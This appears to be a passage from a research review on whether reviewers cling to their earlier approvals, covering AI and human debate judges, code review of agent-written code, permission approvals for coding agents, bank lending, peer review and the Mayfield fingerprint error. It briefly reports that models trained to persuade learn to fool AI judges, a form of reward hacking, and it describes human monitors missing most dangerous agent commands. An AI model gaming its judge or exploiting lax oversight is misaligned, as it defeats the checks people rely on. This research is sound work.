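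Voting was much less useful in groups where most members held the wrong general belief. After the debate, the majority in these groups was right only 41.7% of the time, or 44.4% when votes were weighted by confidence. For example, three engineers who misunderstand how a discount affects refunds could outvote a colleague who understands it.

In one condition, participants read a debate, gave a verdict and then talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Only about 10% of participants changed their verdict during the discussion, compared with 22% during the debate, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

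By then, participants had stated two verdicts, and commitment to the second might have made them less willing to change it. They may also have had little left to learn, because everyone in the group had read the same arguments. In another condition, participants talked with two AI models, each of which argued for one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% with the debate and to 57.1% after the conversation, but neither gain was statistically significant.

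### AI judges

The same debates gave mixed results when AI models judged them. Most models could already answer many of the questions without the debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that some AI judges would start out wrong. GPT-5.2 then became more accurate if its assigned belief was true (86% to 99%) and less accurate if it was false (17% to 6%). Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same directions, but by less. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate even when its assigned belief was false (3.5% to 20.2%).

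GPT-5.2's shifts resemble Rabin and Schrag's model, in which a person can read contrary evidence as support. But the instructions offer a simpler explanation. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

The small open models also tended to favour whichever argument came first, a weakness that had little to do with beliefs. When Carro and colleagues assigned Gemma the true belief, it was right 72% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first, and 20% if that argument came second.

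AI judges also tended to give in to a majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it at least as often as those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas.

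Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that were given the backgrounds and COVID-19 views of their human participants. With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without personas. An AI judge that performs well on existing arguments may still be vulnerable to models trained to persuade it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that such training teaches models to fool the judge, and that adding a debate opponent reduces the problem.

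### Judges with nothing to defend

The human judges in these experiments had stated a belief, which is a much smaller commitment than approving a piece of work. When a judge wrongly called a claim about masks false, nothing was put into use, no colleague relied on the verdict, and changing it required no repairs. The judges had also done no research before their first verdict, whereas the engineer has spent hours testing the refund function. The judges had less reason to defend their verdict, but also less evidence for it. Their readiness to switch may therefore be weak evidence of how the engineer would behave.

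The experiments also don't show how much the first verdict mattered, even to these judges, because all of them gave one. Some earlier debate studies used separate groups of judges, including one that answered the questions without any debate. Carro and colleagues instead questioned the same people before and after the debate. This let them count corrections and harmful reversals, but they had no judges who saw the debate without first giving a verdict.

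Researchers could easily test the effect of commitment by asking only a random half of the judges for a verdict before the debate. Commitment should make that half less accurate at the end if most people would get the question wrong at first, but it could make them more accurate if most would get it right, so the choice of questions matters. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take nearly 400 judges in each half, about four times as many as judged the basic debates for Carro and colleagues.

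A later version could tell the debaters about the judge's first verdict. Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters what judges believed. But an engineer's approval is usually on record, and a debater defending the refund function could remind the engineer of the tests it passed. In Rahman and colleagues' debates with AI judges, accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew a judge's background and general views on COVID-19, and 77.3% when they did not. The debaters did not know the judge's verdict on the claim under debate, so they could not appeal to it.

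## Code review: experiments and repository records

Nothing depended on the judges' verdicts in the debate experiments. But when a developer approves code, the code goes into use, other people build on it, and the approval stays on record under the developer's name.

On GitHub, the largest site for open-source software, developers propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines they have edited. Other developers read it and post comments that everyone involved can see immediately. If they ask for corrections, the author submits a revised version, sometimes for several rounds. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the shared code.

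The engineer who approved the refund function could encounter it again in several situations. The author might revise it before the merge. A later pull request might edit it or add something that relies on it, such as the revenue report. A colleague might report a bug or propose reverting the change, which would restore the earlier code.

These encounters challenge the earlier approval to different degrees. A revised version usually follows a request for corrections, so the reviewer has already criticized the work, and commitment to that criticism would make them too strict. A pull request for the revenue report shows only the new lines, and the engineer can approve them without looking at the refund function again. A bug report or a proposal to revert the change challenges the approval directly. These should be common, since *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study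 of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved.

### Inspecting the same work twice

*Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) describes an experiment that comes close to a repeated review. In it, 31 teams of students looked for defects in a requirements document, which describes what a program should do, and inspected it again after the defects found in the first round were removed. *Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) reports that the second round brought significantly smaller benefits but was still worthwhile for most teams.

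Defects left over from a first round are harder to find, as in the earlier example of two reviews, so the drop is not evidence that the teams had grown attached to their first verdict. Measuring attachment would require fresh teams to look for the same leftover defects.

The bugs that survive a first approval in real projects often resemble the refund fault. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identifies 187 bugs that reviewers missed in 77 GitHub projects. About 51% were semantic, meaning that the code didn't do what its authors intended, and only 1.6% concerned memory. These figures leave out the bugs that reviewers caught, so they don't prove that semantic bugs are harder to spot. Semantic bugs may just be more common than other kinds.

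A second review can also be more careful than the first for reasons unrelated to commitment. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers in the Chromium OS project were more likely to notice a security defect if the change was marked as a bug fix. An engineer who sees the refund function again in a pull request titled "fix refunds" may read it more suspiciously than the first time. The paper also found that people who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to identify security defects, and suggests fatigue, haste or a lack of specialist skills as possible reasons.

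### Seeing somebody else's comment

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether a visible comment draws reviewers' attention to one kind of bug and away from others. They randomly assigned 85 developers to review a code change with or without an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. The comment was about either a missing null check, which makes the program crash on an empty value, or a corner case, an unusual input that the code handles wrongly. The change also contained a second bug of the same kind and one of a different kind.

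| Comment was about | Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | Another null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null check | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null check | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first comparison shows a clear effect. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would not normally look for and do not distract them from the rest. But without any comment, 64% of reviewers found the null bug in one code change and 12% found the one in the other, so the reminder may have helped because the second bug was well hidden. The experiment was also too small to rule out distraction. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance or a real effect of distraction.

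AI-written comments seem to steer people more. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted faults. The developers completed 72 reviews, some unaided and some starting from a GPT-4 review. When given GPT-4's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it flagged. They reported more minor issues than unaided reviewers but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. In a third condition, a review presented as automatic listed every planted fault, and reviewers again concentrated on the places it flagged.

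If a critique has the same effect in a second review, the engineer will check the discount calculation carefully but may overlook another fault twenty lines down. A fresh reviewer given the same critique would be at the same risk.

A number supplied by someone else can shift how people judge code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) told some of their 256 participants that an expert system had rated a piece of code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, told others that it had given an 8, and gave the rest no rating. The system was fictitious. Both professionals and students who were told "8" rated the code as harder to understand than the other two groups did. In an earlier experiment with 43 students, a made-up score displayed beside the code shifted ratings by 1.29 standard deviations, a large effect. Difficulty ratings have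 no correct answer, though, and neither experiment tested whether people given a misleading score missed more bugs.

In *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, Thongtanunam and Hassan analysed 83,750 proposed changes to two large open-source systems, OpenStack and Qt. Whether a reviewer voted in favour was strongly related to earlier reviewers' votes and comments, and to how often the reviewer had worked with the change's author. Earlier approvals may have swayed later reviewers, but a good change would also win approval from several people who never saw each other's votes. The level of agreement among reviewers' votes was also related to later defects, though Thongtanunam notes that the characteristics of the change and the overall amount of reviewing mattered more.

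### Where the file appears in the list

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and other factors.

In a later experiment, 106 developers reviewed a change of five files with one bug in the first file and another in the last. One bug was in a function that should have given a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4 but left out level 2. When its file came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found this bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program overwrite one shipping cost with another. Developers found this bug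 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, which is not a significant difference.

Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% thought the position of the bugs had not affected whether they found them. Developers seem more willing to acknowledge this risk in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9% of whom worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs.

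File order could make a reviewer appear committed to an earlier approval. If a refund function is in the last of five files, an engineer may skim it in the first review and skim it again when the author submits a revised version with the files in the same alphabetical order. A study comparing that engineer with a fresh reviewer would have to show both of them the files in the same order. Otherwise, researchers might mistake an effect of file order for commitment.

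### The missing comparison with a new reviewer

These experiments all test influences from outside the reviewer, such as a colleague's comment, an invented score or the layout of the page. None of the participants had already approved the code. Hiding an earlier comment might stop a colleague's judgment from influencing a reviewer, but it would not help an engineer who remembers giving the approval.

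None of them gave the original reviewer and a new one the same code and the same critique, and none measured how often reviewers withdraw an approval when new evidence arrives. Repositories hold some of the relevant data, including who approved a change, who later reported a bug and who reverted it. But reversions are not a reliable sign that the original reviewer changed their mind. Another maintainer may revert code that the reviewer still thinks is sound, and a reviewer who agrees that the code is faulty may ask for a repair instead.

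Researchers could use reviewers' holidays as a rough natural experiment. When the original reviewer is away, someone else has to handle bug reports, and the timing of a holiday has little to do with whether a report is right. Researchers could compare how often original and substitute reviewers dismiss reports that later prove correct and accept reports that prove mistaken. A substitute who knows the code less well might do worse on both counts, which would hide some of the commitment bias.

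### How much agent-written code people keep

People now make these decisions about a great deal of AI-written code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, to see how they make them. The developers chose to log their sessions publicly, so they may not be typical.

Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Users decided not to commit most of the rest, and the agent itself rewrote some of it. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, and 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed.

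Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better-targeted code or less scrutiny. Another of their results gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny. A code-checking program flagged 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, against 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Still, the projects people hand over entirely to an agent may differ from the others, and some kinds of code are more prone to these vulnerabilities.

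The users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something had failed, and they did so about as often when vibe coding. However, they were mostly responding to work they had just received, and people may be less ready to reject code they approved last week. The survival figures only track code up to the commit, so they don't test this.

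### Merged, repaired or left alone

Merge rates measure a later decision, whether a project accepts the finished change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counts 33,596 agent-written pull requests, of which projects merged 24,014 (71.5%). The rate was 84% for documentation and 43% for pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. The two figures for agents probably describe the same merges, because the second study left out pull requests that were still open, and 24,014 is 76.8% of the 31,268 it included.

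Projects merge pull requests written by people only slightly more often than those written by agents. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code for setting up servers and networks, projects merged 78.9% of 199,343 human-written requests. The lower rate for agents doesn't show that reviewers are strict with them, since the agents' code may have deserved an even lower rate.

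Merge speed is just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agent-written pull requests were merged faster on average, but simpler tasks may explain part of this. Pull requests from four of the five agents studied also attracted more comments than human-written ones, which is some evidence that reviewers did not all approve them without scrutiny.

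Pull requests often have no recorded review by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by AI agents. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 31% of human-written ones. When people did comment on an agent's work, about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent.

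A person may still have merged the change, with or without reading the code closely. Researchers studying commitment in these records have to decide whether merging counts as an approval. Someone who merged a change because an AI reviewer had passed it may feel little need to defend it.

Less is documented about what happens after code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of follow-up fixes, cites two earlier findings. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems flagged by code-checking software remained in the latest version of the project. Rahman and Shihab found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but when they do, it is more often to correct a fault than to adapt the code to a new need.

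Fewer modifications could mean that the code works or that nobody goes back to it. These findings also do not include withdrawn approvals. A developer or another agent can repair the refund function without asking the engineer whether it should have passed review.

### Approving 97% of requests

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic used the figure to argue for replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, but acknowledged that most are probably for safe, routine commands.

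A 97% approval rate is compatible with both excellent and very poor reviewing. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A user who refuses all 100, along with 200 harmless ones, approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses 14 dangerous requests and 286 harmless ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

According to an account on the website Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, this decline would raise the approval rate by just 0.12 percentage points, so a company that watched only the approval rate would probably not notice it.

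Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they wanted something else, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

The falling block rate resembles the rise in approvals as reviewers gained experience in *Habituation at the Gate*. In both cases reviewers were judging new work, so habit or tiredness could explain the results without any commitment to earlier approvals. But someone who has approved 50 steps of a task may also be reluctant to stop it at the 51st. An experimenter could separate tiredness from commitment by moving tired testers into a session someone else had been supervising. If they became better at blocking dangerous commands than testers who stayed in their own sessions, tiredness could not explain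 the difference, although the change of task might make them slightly more alert.

### Approvals that rest on earlier approvals

As agents produce more code, more of what reviewers see will rely on code that somebody has already approved. In the SWE-chat sessions, the share of vibe coding rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer initially received many more pull requests, which increased the maintainers' workload.

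Suppose an agent builds the revenue report on the refund function, a sales forecast on the report, and then a tool that orders stock according to the forecast. The engineer approves each in turn. The forecast's tests may all pass even if the report is wrong, because they use its figures without checking them. If ten changes in such a chain each have an independent 5% chance of containing a fault that review missed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is faulty.

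Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that weaknesses at one stage of a coding-agent system can invalidate conclusions drawn at later stages. In a large organisation's code, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so a reviewer can only see the evidence behind an earlier decision if it was recorded. Jarmak draws on 164 scholarly works and on records from practice, but this part is an argument about how errors spread, not a measurement of whether people who approved the first change in a chain judge the later ones differently.

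A long chain could also strengthen commitment bias, because a reviewer who admitted one fault would have to reconsider all the later approvals, as with successive generations of AI agents. No study described here has measured this effect in code review. Researchers could test whether reviewers take longer to accept correct bug reports about a function when more of the code they have approved depends on it. They would need to compare these reviewers with maintainers who had approved none of that code, since anyone would hesitate before changing a function that ten other programs use.

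## Lenders, peer reviewers and forensic examiners who re-examine their own approvals

Code repositories record who approved a change, but seldom whether that person later had doubts. Banks keep better records of this. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank has to decide whether to set aside money for the expected loss (a provision) and later whether to write off the loan. Taking either step means admitting that the loan has gone wrong, and the people who decide have often backed the loan themselves.

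### Bad loans under new management

Two decades after his experiment with the Adams & Smith case, Barry Staw and two colleagues looked for the same effect in 132 California banks over nine years (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997, *Escalation at the credit window*). If senior managers cling to loans they are responsible for, banks should recognise more losses after those managers leave. Executive turnover did predict both loan-loss provisions and write-offs.

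Staw and colleagues found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the objection that managers lost their jobs because of bad loans. Something else could still have caused both the turnover and the write-offs, such as a new owner who replaced the managers and ordered a clean-up of the accounts.

New managers may also have reasons of their own to recognise losses. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) studied Indian government-owned banks, whose chief executives must leave at 60 regardless of the bank's performance. They compared banks going through 79 such changes with similar banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter. Provisions relative to income rose by 8.5% in the new chief executive's first quarter.

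That resembles Staw's result, with a cleaner comparison, but Sarkar and colleagues conclude that newcomers who can't yet tell which loans are sound are protecting themselves against blame for someone else's mistakes. Lending also fell by 7% during the year of the change, and they found no sign that this came from newcomers cutting off bad loans that their predecessors had kept alive. The bank's shares lost 1.7% around the new chief executive's first results, although investors usually welcome a company being open about its losses. But the extra provisions did predict later bad loans, so the newcomers were at least partly right, and their predecessors may have been slow to recognize the losses.

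Someone who takes over the refund function is in a similar position. If they approve it, they share the blame for any fault, but if they reject it, the blame stays with the engineer who approved it. A difference between the two reviewers' verdicts could therefore come from the newcomer's caution as well as the engineer's commitment to the earlier approval.

### When a downgrade brings scrutiny

Banks have tried to stop their staff from escalating their commitment to borrowers. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that monitoring decision makers more closely or replacing them reduced escalation in commercial lending. But the prospect of intervention also made some decision makers reluctant to downgrade a borrower, and they escalated their commitment to the borrowers they had not downgraded.

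This reluctance can make monitoring look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 borrowers deserve a downgrade, and without monitoring the bank would cut lending to 50 of them. With monitoring, officers downgrade 60, and the bank cuts lending to 48 of those. The officers avoid downgrading the other 40, and the bank cuts lending to only 10 of them. The bank has cut lending to 80% of the downgraded borrowers, but to only 58 borrowers in total, 8 more than it would have without monitoring.

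Bank records can also show whether officers misjudge their borrowers or just don't report what they know. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. Each loan officer managed a set of firms and rated their risk every month from 1 (the lowest) to 5. The bank's policy was to move a firm to a different officer after about three years, so officers knew when a successor was likely to start checking their work.

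During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firms, and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after the researchers accounted for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, with a handover likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same thing happened with firms that the officer ended up keeping, so the prospect of a handover was enough. Ratings that a computer calculated from the firms' accounts and repayment history showed no such change.

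Loan officers had good reason to delay bad news. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If the successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no harm.

An officer who can rate a firm accurately when someone is about to check either already knew about the problem or could have found out. Commitment bias in the officer's judgment would be harder to overcome just because a check was coming. Around a scheduled handover, the departing officer's ratings predicted default as well as the newcomer's did, so a lasting distortion in how the officer saw the firm seems unlikely. However, the newcomer may have relied on the departing officer's files, which would make their ratings more alike. Hertzberg and colleagues also found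 that rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, and a stronger effect on officers who had originated more loans than the median.

These results fit the models in which people stay consistent to protect their reputation. Dorison and colleagues, by contrast, found that making a decision public had no detectable effect. The difference may be that the loan officers had their careers at stake, while Dorison's participants had only a few cents. If the engineer is more like a loan officer, a manager may get a more honest answer about whether the critique is right by first announcing that someone else will look at the function next week.

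### Rating the people one hired

David Schoorman tested whether supervisors' involvement in hiring or promoting an employee affects how they later rate that employee in *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988), using appraisals of 354 clerical employees in a large public-sector organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in the decision and agreed with it gave higher ratings than those who had played no part, while supervisors who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings.

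The third group makes this comparison better than those in most field studies, but nobody assigned supervisors to the groups at random. Supervisors may have supported the stronger candidates and opposed the weaker ones. If so, the three groups of employees should have performed differently, and fair ratings would show the pattern Schoorman found.

In the laboratory studies, researchers controlled who rated whom. Angelovski and colleagues found biased ratings by managers in all four versions of their hiring experiment, so real differences in talent do not seem to explain the whole effect. But in Slaughter and Greguras's experiment, people did not mark down candidates they had rejected. The low ratings from Schoorman's dissenting supervisors may therefore owe more to employees' actual weaknesses, or to resentment at having been overruled, which nobody in Slaughter and Greguras's experiment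 experienced.

For AI review, this suggests that estimates of commitment bias based on records of who approved what will be too high if reviewers had any skill the first time. Engineers who approved a function will keep a higher opinion of it than those who wanted to reject it, partly because approved functions are better on average.

### Scores after the authors reply

Many computer science conferences include a second review. Reviewers score a paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good replies.

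*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from several conferences on how often reviewers changed their scores. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, reviewers changed the score in 9.8% of 12,154 reviews, and they joined the discussion after the authors' reply in only about a third of cases. At ACL 2018, a conference on language processing, 13% of scores changed, which probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers. At CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, the average score stayed the same after 41% of 2,273 replies and moved by at least one point after six of them.

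These figures don't establish that reviewers are stubborn, because some replies contain nothing that should change a score, and nobody knows how many. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in which they controlled both the paper and the correction.

The participants were 108 researchers from nine American universities, all of whom were doing or had finished a doctorate and had recently published in computer science. Each spent half an hour on a video call reviewing a made-up paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The paper's main result was an animated graph. Half of the participants saw the full animation, and the other half saw it frozen on its first frame, which made the tool look almost useless. The frozen graph showed an improvement from 2.21 to 2.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the full animation showed an improvement to 2.63.

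The review form asked for comments on any animated figures. When participants in the second group said they had seen none, the experimenter pretended to be surprised, blamed a technical error and suggested reloading the page. The graph then worked, and participants could revise their scores. They believed the study was about animation in papers.

| Average score | Before seeing the working graph | After revising | People who saw it working from the start |
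|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score rates how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, so it should respond most to a better graph. Participants' revised evaluation scores matched those of people who had never given a lower score. Their revised overall scores made up three quarters of the difference, and the remainder could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues had predicted anchoring but found no evidence of it.

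This null result deserves more weight than most of the positive findings from the professions, because the trial had a proper comparison group. All participants ended up with the same evidence, but only half had recorded an earlier verdict. The debate experiments with human judges lacked this comparison.

The result is also less precise than the averages suggest. A randomly chosen overall score from someone who had seen the working graph all along would be higher than a randomly chosen revised score 50.5% of the time, counting ties as half. With no anchoring, this should be 50%. The margin of error runs from 40% to 61%, which includes the 58.6% found before the revision, so the overall scores alone cannot rule out that the gap between the groups stayed about the same. The evaluation scores are more conclusive. Their figure fell from 64% to 49%, with an upper limit of 59%, so complete anchoring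 is unlikely but a modest amount is still possible.

Only 15 of the 54 participants who saw the graph change raised their overall score. The other 72% kept theirs, even though the paper's main result had improved so much. But people who had seen the better result from the beginning scored the paper only slightly higher, so those who kept their scores may not have been ignoring the improvement. The same could be true of reviewers at real conferences, who also rarely change their scores.

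Among participants who were not confident in their review, revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unconfident participants who had seen the working graph throughout. Confident participants in both groups averaged 6.00. Each group had only 13 unconfident participants, so this difference is at most a reason to run another study.

The trial made it unusually easy for participants to change their minds. They had not misread anything, because the fault lay with the web page. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because reviewers might otherwise have kept a low score to punish the authors for carelessness. The participants also revised their scores within minutes, at the suggestion of an experimenter on the call, and the revision was good news for the authors. By contrast, the engineer who withdraws approval of the refund function has to admit having missed a fault, and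 the withdrawal is bad news for everyone who has used the function since. The trial is good evidence that writing down a verdict does not by itself hold people to it very firmly, but it did not test cases where the verdict was the reviewer's own mistake.

### The fingerprint on the detonator bag

The FBI's identification of Brandon Mayfield was a very public mistake of this kind. In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared it with other countries. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and produced a list of 20 candidates, including Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was his. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

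The US Justice Department's inspector general investigated the error and published a report in 2006. It found that as many as ten details in the two prints corresponded in position, which is extraordinarily rare. The examiners then began to see further similarities in blurred parts of the Madrid print because they had seen those features in Mayfield's prints. This is close to Rabin and Schrag's model, in which people misread ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. At this stage it was confirmation bias, since it helped produce the verdict and so could not have come from defending it.

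The second review began on April 13, when the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, the FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident" in the identification, although they had not yet found out why the Spanish laboratory disagreed.

On April 21, the unit chief, who had endorsed the match himself, went to Madrid to explain it. According to DOJ OIG, the Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but also several differences that worried them. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger, and the ridges at the bottom had a different shape. The unit chief had an explanation for each difference. He argued that a second touch had left the upper part and that pressure or another separate touch accounted for the lower part.

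Investigators later judged that each explanation for a difference between the prints was plausible, but that there were too many to accept together. If an examiner needs four independent explanations and each has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 24%. A reviewer who answers each point in a critique separately can make the same error even if every answer is reasonable.

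The unit chief left the meeting expecting the Spanish to accept the match. The FBI's legal attaché in Madrid wrote the next day that they had all seemed satisfied. He later told investigators that they had agreed only to look again and that he had not known what they would conclude. Three Spanish teams then re-examined the prints. In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 because it feared he would flee or destroy evidence. The affidavit's account of the Madrid meeting was so ambiguous that the judge apparently believed the Spanish had accepted the match.

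On May 19, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. After examining Daoud's prints, the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24, which was 41 days after it first heard of the Spanish result. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to DOJ OIG, and the FBI formally apologised to him and his family.

The investigators blamed the failure to catch the error mainly on the similarity of the prints and on the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. They thought the FBI should have asked for the full basis of the Spanish result before reaffirming its own, and should have given the prints to an examiner who had not already taken a position.

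Commitment to the verdict probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider, but there are other possible explanations. By April they knew that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist and had contacts with suspected terrorists. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a suspect with a different background. DOJ OIG concluded that what the examiners knew about Mayfield had probably contributed to the failure. They may have treated it as evidence that they were right, although nothing in the investigation tied him to the attacks.

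An outside expert appointed by a court to check the identification made the same mistake, confirming it on May 19, the day the Spanish named Daoud. He had no earlier verdict to defend and no colleagues at the FBI to offend. He knew the FBI's conclusion, so anchoring may have affected him. But his error makes it harder to argue that the FBI's examiners would have caught the mistake if they had not already committed themselves.

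The case is famous because the identification was wrong and another country's police found the right man. If the FBI had been right and had dismissed a mistaken Spanish objection just as hastily, no inspector general would have investigated. The case shows how a laboratory can defend an error, but not how often experts do so.

### Experts who did not recognise their own cases

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), the psychologist Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints from the examiner's own normal casework. Each examiner had declared the pair a match about five years earlier but did not know they had judged it before. The researchers used the publicity around Mayfield by telling the examiners that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to him. Four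 of the five no longer called their pair a match. Three said the prints definitely came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Dror and Charlton followed this with *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), in which six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with misleading background information, for instance that the suspect had confessed. The examiners contradicted their earlier verdict in 4 of 24 judgments with such information and in 2 of 24 without it. Four of the six changed at least one verdict.

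The studies had so few participants that the percentages mean little, but they help interpret a second review. Examiners sometimes reached a different conclusion about the same prints even though they had learned nothing new. If an engineer withdraws an approval after reading a critique, the critique may not be the reason, because some engineers would have changed their verdict anyway. Measuring a critique's effect requires a comparison group that reviews the work again without one.

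Dror's examiners gave up their verdicts readily, whereas the FBI's examiners held on to theirs. Commitment could explain the difference, because Dror's examiners did not know that they had a verdict to defend, but so could the information each group received. Dror's examiners were told that the match was a notorious error, while the FBI's examiners heard only that another laboratory disagreed. A direct test would be to give examiners their own old cases, all with the same new information, and tell a random half that the earlier verdict was theirs.

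### What a reversal costs

The professions differ in several ways that could affect whether people reverse a verdict.

| | Who sees the verdict | Responsibility for the error | New evidence | Cost of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | The bank | High, since the officer manages the borrower | Gradual and often open to interpretation | A smaller portfolio |
| Staff appraisals | The employer | Often shared with others who took part in hiring | Impressions of someone's work | Admitting a poor hire |
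| Peer-review trial | An experimenter | None, because the web page was at fault | A clearly better result | Almost nothing |
| Mayfield case | Foreign police, then a court | High, with three examiners behind the match | A negative result, then another man's print | Embarrassment and a collapsed investigation |
| Dror's experiments | The researchers | Unknown to the examiner | A misleading story | Almost nothing |

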